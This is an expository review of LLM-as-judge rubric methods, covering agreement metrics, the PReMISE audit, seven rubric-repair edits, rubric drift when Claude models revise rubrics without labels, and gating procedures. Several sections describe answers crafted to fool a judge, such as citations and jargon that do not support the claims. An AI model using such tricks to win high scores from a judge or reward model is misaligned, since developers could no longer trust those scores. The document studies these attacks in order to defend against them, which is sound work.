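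A rule based only on who wrote an answer can agree with people about as often as an LLM judge does. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also used LFQA, a set of answers to questions from a Reddit forum, some written by Reddit users and some by ChatGPT. A rule based only on which of the two wrote the answer matched the human ratings 68.1% of the time. The three LLM judges, which read the answers, matched them 65.0% to 71.6% of the time, and none differed significantly from the rule. The judges scored higher on the chance-corrected measure, with at least 0.43 compared with the rule's 0.28.

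### An audit of six sources of rubrics

*PReMISE* (May 2026) tested whether rubrics that agree well with people also do well on other tests of a measuring instrument, as they should if agreement were enough. It measured four properties of rubrics from five earlier methods and its own, using four datasets of paired answers with a preferred answer in each pair.

- **Structure.** Three models vote on five yes-or-no questions about each criterion, such as whether it covers a single behaviour and whether its scope is clear. The score is the average number of questions passed.
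- **Reliability.** This includes Krippendorff's alpha between three judges (DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-235B), along with the effects of reruns and paraphrases.
- **Preference fit.** The main measure is how often a judge with the rubric picks the preferred answer, here averaged over DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-32B.
- **Resistance to false accepts.** The measure is the Verified Fool Rate, the share of deliberately bad answers that get a high score.

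These are the averages for the rubrics as each method produced them, before any repairs.

| Source | Structure (out of 5) | Agreement between judges | Preferred answer picked | Verified Fool Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | .558 | 67.5% | .517 |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | .319 | 68.7% | .297 |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | .513 | 68.2% | .502 |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | .358 | 68.1% | .439 |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | .582 | 68.2% | .330 |
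| *PReMISE* | 4.21 | .531 | 65.0% | .464 |

No source leads on all four measures. CritiQ has the best structure, and AgentEval has the best agreement between judges. Auto-Rubric matches preferences best and has the lowest rate of false accepts, but its judges agree least. Its Verified Fool Rate may be low because its criteria rarely apply. On UltraFeedback, one of the datasets, a typical Auto-Rubric criterion applied to only 3% of prompts, which makes it hard to exploit but also not very useful.

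### What the Verified Fool Rate counts

The rate comes from the attack test described earlier, in which DeepSeek-V3 scores 500 attacking answers per criterion from 0 to 10 and a verifier, Mistral Large 3, checks whether the high scorers really violate the criterion's purpose. For one criterion it is

Verified Fool Rate = answers that score 7 or more and that the verifier calls violations / all answers written for the test

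Suppose 300 of the 500 answers score at least 7 and the verifier classifies 200 of those 300 as violations. The rate is 200/500, or 0.40. The other 100 high-scoring answers don't add to the numerator because the verifier judged their scores deserved. The attacker wrote every answer in the test to fool the judge, so the rate doesn't estimate how often ordinary answers get undeserved high scores. The rate also depends on the attacker, and a more skilful one might find more violations.

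The verifier is itself a language model, so the researchers compared it with three human annotators on 42 high-scoring answers. By majority vote, the annotators called 19 of the answers violations and 23 genuine.

| | People: violation | People: genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier: violation | 16 | 6 |
| Verifier: genuine | 3 | 17 |

People agreed with 16 of the verifier's 22 reports of violations, a precision of 72.7%. The verifier found 16 of the 19 violations, or 84.2%. With only 22 reports, the 95% confidence interval for the precision is wide, from about 52% to 87%.

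*PReMISE* is also unclear about what the verifier was shown. The method section describes it as blind to the attack strategy and the judge's score, the results section mentions only the score, and an appendix describes it as blind to the rubric under test. These descriptions are compatible, but blindness to the rubric would change what the rate means. A verifier without the criterion can detect that an answer looks deceptive, but not whether it violates the criterion's purpose. The paper's formula, however, lists the rubric among the verifier's inputs. Most of the six false alarms were technically correct answers written in a suspicious style. A verifier without the criterion would be expected to make this mistake, but one with the criterion could make it too.

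### Two rubrics with the same agreement

The audit's clearest evidence comes from one dataset, HH-RLHF, which consists of people's choices between two chatbot replies. Two of the rubrics have nearly identical results on it in every row except the last.

| On HH-RLHF | Inverse CAI | AgentEval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of criteria | 3 | 4 |
| Agreement between judges | .805 | .811 |
| Pairs with a changed verdict on reruns | 8.5% | 9.6% |
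| People's choice picked (DeepSeek-V3) | 62.9% | 63.4% |
| Verified Fool Rate | .687 | .295 |

More than two thirds of the attacks succeeded with Inverse CAI's criteria, compared with fewer than a third with AgentEval's. Neither the agreement between judges nor the agreement with people predicted these results.

The verifier's mistakes probably don't explain the gap. In the human check it recognised 84.2% of violations and wrongly flagged 6 of 23 genuine answers, or 26.1%. Let v be the share of all attacks that are high-scoring violations and g the share that are high-scoring but genuine. If the error rates carry over, the measured rate is

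0.842v + 0.261g

For Inverse CAI this has to equal 0.687, and v and g can't add up to more than 1, so v is at least 0.73. For AgentEval it has to equal 0.295, so v is at most 0.35. The corrected gap is therefore at least 0.38, almost as large as the measured gap of 0.39, but this estimate is rough because the error rates come from 42 answers.

Agreement with people depended on how the judge used the rubric. The figures in the table come from a prompt in which DeepSeek-V3 read the whole rubric and gave one verdict. When it scored each criterion before choosing, it agreed with people 57.3% of the time with Inverse CAI and 63.5% with AgentEval. A developer who tried both prompts would have had some reason to be suspicious.

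### Preference accuracy without a rubric

*PReMISE* also ran its judges without a rubric. These are the averages over the four datasets when the judge gave a single verdict on each pair.

| Judge | No rubric | The six rubric sources |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.8% | 65.2% to 68.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.3% | 67.9% to 70.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.4% | 63.6% to 67.0% |

The lowest figure in each row belongs to *PReMISE*'s own rubric before repair. The other five sources stay within 0.7 points of the no-rubric result for DeepSeek-V3, 0.5 for Kimi and 1.6 for Qwen. (With the prompt that scores each criterion first, DeepSeek-V3 seems to fall to 59.1% without a rubric. But on two of the datasets it often failed to return a usable answer, and it ended up below 50%. That figure would make any rubric look like a great improvement.)

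A likely explanation is that the preferred answer in an ordinary pair is often better in several ways at once, so it wins under many different rubrics. The judge's default standard for a good answer also resembles most people's. It is less likely that the rubrics have no effect on the judges' verdicts, because the Verified Fool Rates, which come from the same DeepSeek-V3, vary a great deal with the criteria, although that test scores one criterion at a time.

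Similar accuracy can hide very different verdicts. Suppose two rubrics each lead a judge to people's choice in 68% of pairs. Each is then wrong on 32%. If their mistakes fall on different pairs, they disagree with each other on 64% of all pairs. In general, two evaluators that each match the same choices a share *a* of the time can disagree on up to

2(1 − a)

of the pairs, as long as *a* is at least one half. At 95% the limit is 10%, so very high agreement does restrict how different two evaluators can be. At the levels in the *PReMISE* audit it restricts them very little, and a developer could change what the judge measures without seeing this number move.

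Accuracy was highest on UltraFeedback, whose preference labels came from an AI model rather than from people. DeepSeek-V3 without a rubric picked the preferred answer 82.0% of the time on that dataset, compared with 56.9% to 69.3% on the other three. The audit's highest preference accuracy therefore measures how often one model agrees with another.

### Accuracy on test sets full of flawed answers

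Agreement can mislead even when every label is correct. To test a judge, developers often take good answers and plant faults in them, and since one good answer can yield many faulty ones, most of the test set ends up flawed. If f is the flawed share of the set, then

accuracy = f × (share of flawed answers caught) + (1 − f) × (share of correct answers passed)

Asgari and colleagues calculated this for their security reports, using verdicts from Claude Sonnet 5.5 in October 2026. The shorter of their two generated rubrics, which required remedies that the task did not, passed 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. On a set where nine in ten reports are flawed, its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.986 + 0.1 × 0.056, or 89%. The table also includes their hand-written rubric and a rubric that fails every report, along with Cohen's kappa calculated from the same rates.

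| Rubric | Correct passed | Flawed caught | Accuracy, half flawed | Accuracy, nine tenths flawed | Kappa, nine tenths flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 5.6% | 98.6% | 52% | 89% | 0.07 |
| Hand-written | 97.2% | 83.3% | 90% | 85% | 0.49 |
| Fails everything | 0% | 100% | 50% | 90% | 0 |

On the set where nine tenths of the answers are flawed, the ranking by accuracy is reversed, and the rubric that never passes anything scores highest. The generated rubric becomes more accurate than the hand-written one once the flawed share exceeds about 86%. On a set of mostly good answers, a judge can instead score well by passing everything.

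Kappa identifies the useless rubrics, but it also depends on the mix of correct and flawed answers. For the hand-written rubric, it falls from about 0.80 on the balanced set to 0.49 on the lopsided one, even though the rubric and judge are the same. The share of correct answers the judge passes and the share of flawed answers it catches don't depend on the mix in this way, so Asgari and colleagues recommend reporting both.

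Raw agreement can also mislead on graded scales. On HelpSteer2, giving every reply the most common level for each quality, without reading it, would have matched 60.0% of the human ratings. That is more than GPT-5.6 Luna (39.2%), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (46.8%) or Gemini 3.8 Flash (54.6%) matched.

A test set also covers only the faults somebody thought of. The hand-written rubric scored 83.3% because it caught all 60 reports with a planted flaw but none of the 12 that left out a real problem its author hadn't planned for. On the smaller set, which had only planted flaws, it had caught them all.

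### What agreement does establish

If a judge is meant to measure people's opinions, its agreement with people is direct evidence of validity. A company that wants to know which of two replies its users will prefer can ask users about a sample of pairs and check how often the judge picks the same reply. For this purpose, the judge can rely on length or formatting, as long as later replies resemble the sample and the users' taste doesn't change.

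For other constructs, agreement sets a minimum. Suppose experts check some of the labels and find that a share *b* of them is correct, and that the judge agrees with a share *a* of all the labels. The judge is then right on at least

a + b − 1

of the answers. With 85% agreement and labels that are 90% correct, the minimum is 75%. This holds however the judge reaches its verdicts, and it holds for the writing judge in the invented example, which really is right about 85% of those 200 answers.

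But the minimum applies only to answers with the same mix of cases. If a developer uses the writing judge's scores to train a chatbot, the chatbot will learn to write well, and polished wrong answers will become more common. If they rise from 15 to 60 in every 200 answers, the judge will accept all 60, and the agreement measured before training won't reflect the increase.

Agreement can also show that a judge does one particular job as well as a person. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested Jev on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by learners of English that trained raters had scored on six traits. Jev's scores had a rank correlation of 0.481 with the average of two raters' scores, and the two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.483 with each other. This comparison favours Jev slightly, because an average of two raters is less noisy than a single rater. But Jev gave the same level as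 the human label only 13.4% of the time, while the two raters gave the same level as each other 51.4% of the time. When Jev's level differed from the label, it was nearly always too low.

The LLM judges were too strict as well. Adding one level to every score raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's exact agreement from 29.8% to 59.6% and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 14.1% to 46.8%. The paper's tentative explanation is that the raters had learned to compare each essay with those of other learners, while the judges took the top level, "native-like facility", literally. Part of the gap also comes from how the study rounded the labels. On this evidence, a school could use Jev to rank essays about as well as one rater would, but could not use its raw scores to decide who passes.

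The most revealing cases are answers that have the quality being measured without the features that usually accompany it, or those features without the quality. In the invented example, these are the 30 answers that are either accurate but clumsy or polished but wrong. Both judges agree with people on 85% of all answers, but on these 30 the writing judge never agrees with them, while the fact-checking judge still agrees about 85% of the time. A random sample will contain few such answers, so the developer has to find or write them and have people label them before seeing the judge's verdicts. Invariance and sensitivity tests use the same principle, but separate the quality from everything else by editing an answer.

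## Rewriting a rubric so that it measures what was meant

When a developer finds that the judge passes bad answers or fails good ones, the rubric's wording is usually the easiest thing to change. But new wording that corrects those verdicts can also shift the standard for all other answers. *PReMISE* tries to limit this risk by letting a model repair a criterion only with edits from a fixed list of seven.

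### Seven edits

The table applies each edit to a criterion for the shop's chatbot from the return-policy example. The wordings are invented.

| Edit | Failure it targets | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability gate | The criterion affects answers to unrelated questions | "Gives the return deadline." | "If the customer asks about returns, gives the return deadline. Otherwise skip this criterion." |
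| Do-not-reward clause | The judge rewards length or formatting | "Is well organised." | "Is well organised. Give no credit for headings or bullet points that only break up the text." |
| Score cap | An answer scores well despite a fatal error | "Score accuracy from 1 to 5." | "Score accuracy from 1 to 5. Give at most 2 if the deadline conflicts with the policy." |
| Splitting | One criterion mixes several qualities | "Is accurate, polite and complete." | Three criteria, one for each quality |
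| Observable behaviour | An abstract term leaves the judge to guess | "Is helpful." | "Tells the customer what to bring, where to go and by when." |
| Note on known false positives | A familiar trick fools the judge | "Shows knowledge of the policy." | "Shows knowledge of the policy. The words 'according to our policy' don't count unless the rule that follows is right." |
| Non-compensation rule | Other qualities make up for a core failure | "Average accuracy, clarity and completeness." | "If accuracy is below 3, the total is at most 2. Otherwise average the three." |

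The gate in *PReMISE*'s example gives 0 when a criterion doesn't apply. This is harmless when a judge compares two answers to the same question, because both get 0. But in an average over many criteria, the 0 would lower the score of every answer about opening hours, so skipping the criterion is safer.

A score cap works inside one criterion, while a non-compensation rule works across criteria and so changes how the scores are combined. Both need a condition that the judge can apply without much discretion. "Cap the score if there is a serious error" leaves the judge to decide what is serious. The halo effect can make a condition based on another score fail, as it did in the tick-removal example. A yes-or-no condition that names the fault is harder to escape, such as "if the answer recommends covering the tick with any substance, the total is at most 4". The condition can also be too broad.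 *PReMISE*'s example caps accuracy at 2 out of 5 for any verifiably false claim, so a wrong date in an aside limits the score as much as a dangerous dose.

Replacing an abstract term is the edit most likely to change what a rubric measures. In one example from *PReMISE*, "good reasoning ability" is replaced by a requirement to identify assumptions, derive intermediate steps and draw conclusions that follow. A correct two-line answer could lose marks under this wording even if its reasoning is sound, because the criterion now measures how much reasoning the answer shows.

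### Accepting or rejecting an edit

For each criterion, a model receives a packet of answers that the judge scored rightly, wrongly or inconsistently, and proposes new wordings that use one or more of the seven edits. A rewritten criterion can have at most 150 words, two do-not-reward clauses and one applicability gate. The model also predicts how well each combination of edits will work, and the most promising versions go on to a test with answers held back for the purpose. *PReMISE* accepts a new version only if

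false accepts (new) < false accepts (old)

reliability (new) ≥ reliability (old) − δ

where δ is the loss of reliability that the developer will tolerate. The full procedure also limits any loss in predicting people's preferences. If no version passes, the criterion keeps its old wording.

The table shows averages over four datasets in May 2026. False accepts are the deliberately bad answers that DeepSeek-V3 scored highly (the Verified Fool Rate), and agreement is Krippendorff's alpha among three judges.

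| Version of the rubric | False accepts | Agreement between judges | Preferred answer picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 46.4% | .531 | 65.0% |
| Edited, no loss of reliability allowed | 36.0% | .519 | 64.9% |
| Edited, any loss allowed | 29.9% | .488 | 64.8% |
| Selected by preference, not edited | 43.2% | .499 | 68.6% |

Agreement fell slightly even when the rule allowed no loss, probably because the rule and the final audit used different answers. The edited sets also have 18 criteria instead of 20, so the two that dropped out could explain part of the improvement, but not all of it. Even if every attack had succeeded on both, removing them would have lowered the average only to 40.4%.

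More than a third of the attacks still succeeded after the cautious repair. Fewer succeeded against AgentEval's four general criteria without any repair. The results are for all seven edits together, so they don't show which ones helped.

A more serious gap is that the acceptance rule doesn't count good answers that fail under the new wording. A wording that lowered every score would also reduce false accepts. Accuracy on pairs wouldn't reveal this, because the same answer wins if both scores drop by two points. A developer who uses these edits should also count how many good answers reach the pass mark before and after the edit.

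### Why specific criteria began with more false accepts

*PReMISE* attributes the higher rate to precise wording, which gives an attacker a pattern to imitate that a word like "helpful" does not. For example, one *PReMISE* criterion requires an answer to derive its claims from reported evidence or established mechanisms. An attacker can respond with citations and technical vocabulary that don't support the answer's claims.

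How the test counts successes may also favour vague criteria. The verifier can easily see that an answer lacks required evidence, but it is much harder to show that an answer violates "helpful". A low success rate for a vague criterion can therefore mean that nobody can say what would violate it. This is a reason to fix the specific wording rather than return to abstract wording.

### Selecting criteria by human preference

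*PReMISE* builds its rubrics by having a model list the differences between preferred and rejected answers, then merging thousands of these into about twenty criteria. It first ranked the criteria partly by how often they separated the two answers in a pair. That ranking can favour a criterion such as length, which separates many pairs but may score the preferred answer higher only half the time. Preference-based selection scores both answers in each pair and keeps a criterion only if the preferred answer scores higher often enough.

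This raised how often the judges picked the preferred answer from 65.0% to 68.6%, averaged over three judges, two prompts and four datasets. Most of the gain came from UltraFeedback, where an AI model supplied the preference labels and accuracy rose by about 10.5 points. On the three datasets labelled by people, it rose by about 1.4 points on average.

Most of the gain from selecting criteria came from undoing harm that the original rubric had caused. When the judge read the whole rubric and gave one verdict, the selected criteria did only 0.8 points better than no rubric with DeepSeek-V3 and 0.2 points better with Kimi K2.5. With Qwen3-32B, they did 0.6 points worse than no rubric.

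A rubric can also predict preferences better by measuring taste more accurately. The criteria mined from Arena-Expert, a set of votes on chatbot answers, require section headers, as many facts per sentence as possible, and comparisons in a table with labelled rows and columns. Those mined from HelpSteer3 forbid bullet points unless the user asks for them, while one criterion from UltraFeedback requires exactly three under each category. The HH-RLHF set rewards both answers that accept the user's premise and answers that refute the user's false claims in the first sentence.

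These lists show the criteria that mining produced before the selection step, which may have removed some of them. But the selection step cannot detect whether a criterion is about taste. If people vote for answers with tables, a criterion that requires tables will pass easily, and a judge that uses it will favour an answer with a neat table even if the table gives the wrong return deadline. That is acceptable only if the score is meant to represent what people like. *PReMISE* therefore excludes from its scope safety limits and other rules that should override preferences.

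### Revising a rubric without labels

Developers often ask a model to review a rubric for ambiguity and gaps. Asgari and colleagues tested this on the security reports in October 2026. Claude models revised the rubrics for all 12 cloud environments over four rounds. They were given the facts about each environment and the current checks, but no labelled reports. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then graded 108 reports, 36 of them correct.

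The two starting points were the hand-written rubric and a generated rubric that Opus had revised once after seeing 36 reports labelled pass or fail. That revision had raised the share of correct reports passed from 5.6% to more than 80%. It made remedies optional and added a coverage check, which tested whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the environment. This check caught all 12 reports that left out a problem the rubric's author hadn't planned for.

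| Reviser | Hand-written rubric: correct reports passed | Label-taught rubric: unplanned omissions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 97.2% | 100% |
| Opus 5.5 (two runs) | 5.6% and 11.1% | 25.0% and 8.3% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 5.6% | 66.7% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 63.9% | 25.0% |
| Opus 5.5, same number of checks | 72.2% | 16.7% |
| Opus 5.5, deleting or merging only | 100% | 100% |

The hand-written rubric became too strict. In the payroll environment, three of Opus's final nine checks each failed every correct report. They required a remedy, a mention of missing logs on a second storage account, and a mention of missing locks or deletion protection, none of which the task had asked for.

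The label-taught rubric no longer caught omissions. Opus removed what it called "the vague completeness check" from nearly every environment. Its stated reason in the payroll environment was that the check's example hinted at nonexistent problems with access keys. But the researchers had a longer list of facts, which no reviser saw, and it showed that one account's keys had gone unchanged for 400 days. The deleted check was the only one that failed a report for leaving this out. Sonnet kept the check but turned it into a closed list of known items, and Haiku sometimes wrote the expected answer into it.

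The check was open-ended, as Opus said, but it needed to be in order to cover problems that nobody had listed. This complicates the advice to replace abstract terms with observable ones, because a developer who followed it mechanically would probably have limited this check to listed problems too.

The same drift occurred on data with human labels. In RAGTruth, a revision based on 48 labelled responses raised the share of faithful responses that passed from 42.9% to 71.4% on a separate set. One round of review without labels lowered it to 46.4%, as Opus removed the tolerance for small errors that the rubric had gained from the labels. On SummEdits, the share of good summaries that passed fell from 78.4% to 54.9% after one round.

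The samples are small, but a fall from 97% to 6% is too large to be noise. Although every reviser was a Claude model, some drift would be hard for any model to avoid, because neither the rubric nor the facts about an environment show which problems the developer considers optional.

### Credit and blame for each check

A developer who wants to remove a check needs to know what it contributes. Asgari and colleagues give a simple formula for rubrics in which every check must pass. If n checks fail an answer, each of them receives

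1 / n

of the result, and all other checks receive nothing. When the answer deserved to fail, this share is catch credit. When it deserved to pass, the share is blame.

The formula is an instance of the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Suppose the developer adds the checks to an empty rubric in random order. The verdict changes to "fail" when the developer adds the first of the n failing checks, and each of the n is equally likely to be first.

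In this invented example, the shop's rubric has four checks.

- A: No statement conflicts with the policy.
- B: The answer gives the deadline as 30 days.
- C: The answer mentions the receipt and the packaging.
- D: The answer offers further help.

| Answer | Correct verdict | Checks it fails | Share for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises store credit instead of a card refund | Fail | A | 1 |
| Gives the deadline as 60 days | Fail | A, B | 1/2 |
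| "Please ask at the till." | Fail | B, C, D | 1/3 |
| Gives every condition correctly, then stops | Pass | D | 1 (blame) |
| Gives every condition and offers help | Pass | None | |

Check A has 1.5 points of credit, B has 0.83, and C and D have 0.33 each. These add up to 3, the number of bad answers caught. D also has all the blame. Deleting D would let the fourth answer pass, and all three bad answers would still be caught, because B and C also fail "Please ask at the till." Deleting A would let the store-credit answer through, because no other check fails it.

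The developer has to recalculate the checks' credit after every change. B and C each look safe to delete, but once D is gone, deleting both would let "Please ask at the till" pass. A check with no credit may still be useful, because the labelled answers may not include the fault it guards against.

In the self-review experiment, the revisers deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had a unique catch and only 2 had any blame, so the revisers were removing checks that worked and leaving, or adding, ones that failed correct reports.

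### A gate for changes

Asgari and colleagues propose testing each change to a rubric separately on labelled answers before accepting it, as software teams test a change before they merge it.

- It blocks the deletion of a check that has a unique catch.
- It blocks a new check that has any blame.
- It blocks a rewrite that fails another correct answer or loses a unique catch.

These rules kept the hand-written rubric from becoming much stricter, but they couldn't protect the coverage check. Each environment had only one report with an unplanned omission, and the researchers withheld that report's label from the gate when they scored it, which left the gate without evidence that the check caught anything. They solved this by also freezing every check that came from a person or from labels.

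The combined gate kept 9 of 10 drifting rubrics within 5 points of their starting quality. In the tenth, Sonnet had rewritten the coverage check so heavily that the matching program counted it as new, and the share of correct reports passed fell from 75.0% to 58.3%. On RAGTruth, the gate held the share of faithful responses passed at 71.4%. On SummEdits, it recovered only about half of the loss, to 68.6%, because much of what had been learned from the labels was in clauses inside older checks.

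The gate preserves whatever standard the rubric started with. In a rerun with one of Opus's revisions, the hand-written rubric passed through the gate and still missed all 12 unplanned omissions. Only new labels or a person who notices the gap can correct this kind of fault.

### Diagnosis, locking and counterexamples

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* presents RIFT, a classification of nine ways a rubric can fail, derived from experts' critiques of 85 rubrics. The examples below are invented, and the last column gives the closest edit from *PReMISE*'s list.

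| Failure | Example from a rubric for the shop | Closest edit |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The tone is appropriate." | Observable behaviour |
| Ungrounded verification | "The deadline is correct", with no policy text | None |
| Non-atomic criterion | "Is accurate, polite and complete." | Splitting |
| Missing criterion | Nothing about the deadline | None |
| Rigid criterion | "Gives the deadline in the first sentence." | None |
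| Redundant criteria | "Is clear" and "Is easy to understand" | None |
| Hackable criterion | "Lists at least five conditions." | Do-not-reward clause or note on false positives |
| Misaligned criterion | "Recommends another product." | None |
| Miscalibrated weighting | 5 points for a greeting, 1 for the deadline | Score cap or non-compensation rule |

Five of the nine have no matching edit. None of the seven edits in *PReMISE*'s list removes a requirement, but the generated security rubric failed mainly because it required too much. A developer who used only that list could tighten such a rubric repeatedly without fixing its main fault.

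To test whether measurements could identify these failures, the researchers planted eight of them in 60 rubrics written by human experts. A simple classifier used 17 measurements, such as how essential each criterion seemed to simulated experts, and named the planted fault 75.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 read the rubric and named the fault 56.7% of the time. The comparison favours the classifier because it used the differences between each damaged rubric and its clean original, which developers don't have. Opus also recognised undamaged rubrics as sound only 18% of the time. A reviewer that nearly always finds a fault will keep suggesting changes, which fits the drift under self-review.

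The study also had a panel of five personas, all played by GPT-5.5, judge how essential each criterion was, and compared those judgments with the weights in the experts' rubrics. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed this comparison, the criteria rated less essential tended to have the higher weights. Because the panel was simulated, this is a reason to recheck the weights but doesn't prove that the experts were wrong.

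A judge may also interpret the same rubric differently from one answer to the next. RULERS, the program in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, addresses this by converting the rubric into a fixed checklist and storing a digital fingerprint of the text, so that any later change is detectable. The judge must cite evidence for its decisions, and the program checks the citations against the answer where it can. A formula fitted to 200 human scores then converts the results to the human scale.

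With GPT-4o mini as the judge, RULERS reached a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.708 on a set of student essays. Kappa fell to 0.677 without the fixed checklist, 0.683 without the evidence, and 0.657 without the final step, a fitted formula that adjusts scores to the spread of human scores. Each removal also lowered agreement on the other three datasets, but on the essays the differences were smaller than their standard errors. The formula doesn't explain the whole advantage, since applying it to scores from a plain prompt raised their agreement only from 0.458 to 0.541.

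Locking a rubric protects it from accidental changes, but the paper acknowledges that a vague or misaligned rubric can stay that way once locked. Had the researchers locked the generated security rubric, it would have consistently continued to fail correct reports.

Rubricon, another approach to writing rubrics, has a self-check that requires a wrong answer that would pass and a right answer that would fail. For example, the wrong 60-day answer could pass "helpful, factual, and clear", while the generated security rubric wrongly fails an accurate report without remedies. Checking for both is an improvement on *PReMISE*'s attacks, which target only wrong answers that pass.

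Any such self-check is limited because the model supplies its own idea of a right answer, as Opus did with its test reports for the security rubric. A person should therefore decide whether each proposed answer is right or wrong.

### A procedure that follows from the evidence

1. Have people who know the task label a few dozen real answers as pass or fail, including some that are plain but correct. Then ask a model for a wrong answer that would pass and a right one that would fail, and have the same people label those. Asgari and colleagues tested labelling, with 36 to 48 examples per task. Adding counterexamples is an extrapolation.
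2. Score the labelled answers with the draft rubric, and record the share of right answers that pass and the share of wrong ones that fail. If every check must pass, calculate the credit and blame for each check. Remove or loosen the checks that fail right answers before adding anything. The researchers tested the credit formula, but not this order of work.
3. For each wrong answer that still passes, choose the narrowest suitable edit. *PReMISE* tested the seven edits as a set and found fewer false accepts.
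4. Accept an edit only if, on labelled answers that played no part in writing it, more wrong answers fail and no additional right answers do. *PReMISE* tested a rule about false accepts, and Asgari and colleagues tested rules about both kinds of error. Neither study tested the seven edits under both conditions.
5. Freeze the checks that came from people or labels, and allow a model working alone only to delete or merge the others. Asgari and colleagues tested freezing and delete-only revision separately. Delete-only revision was safe on the security reports and nearly so on RAGTruth, but merging checks on SummEdits cost 8 points of good summaries passed.
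6. Lock the final wording, and score the labelled answers again whenever the judge model changes. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* tested locking with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 models. Repeating the scoring is an untested precaution, though a cheap one once the labels exist.
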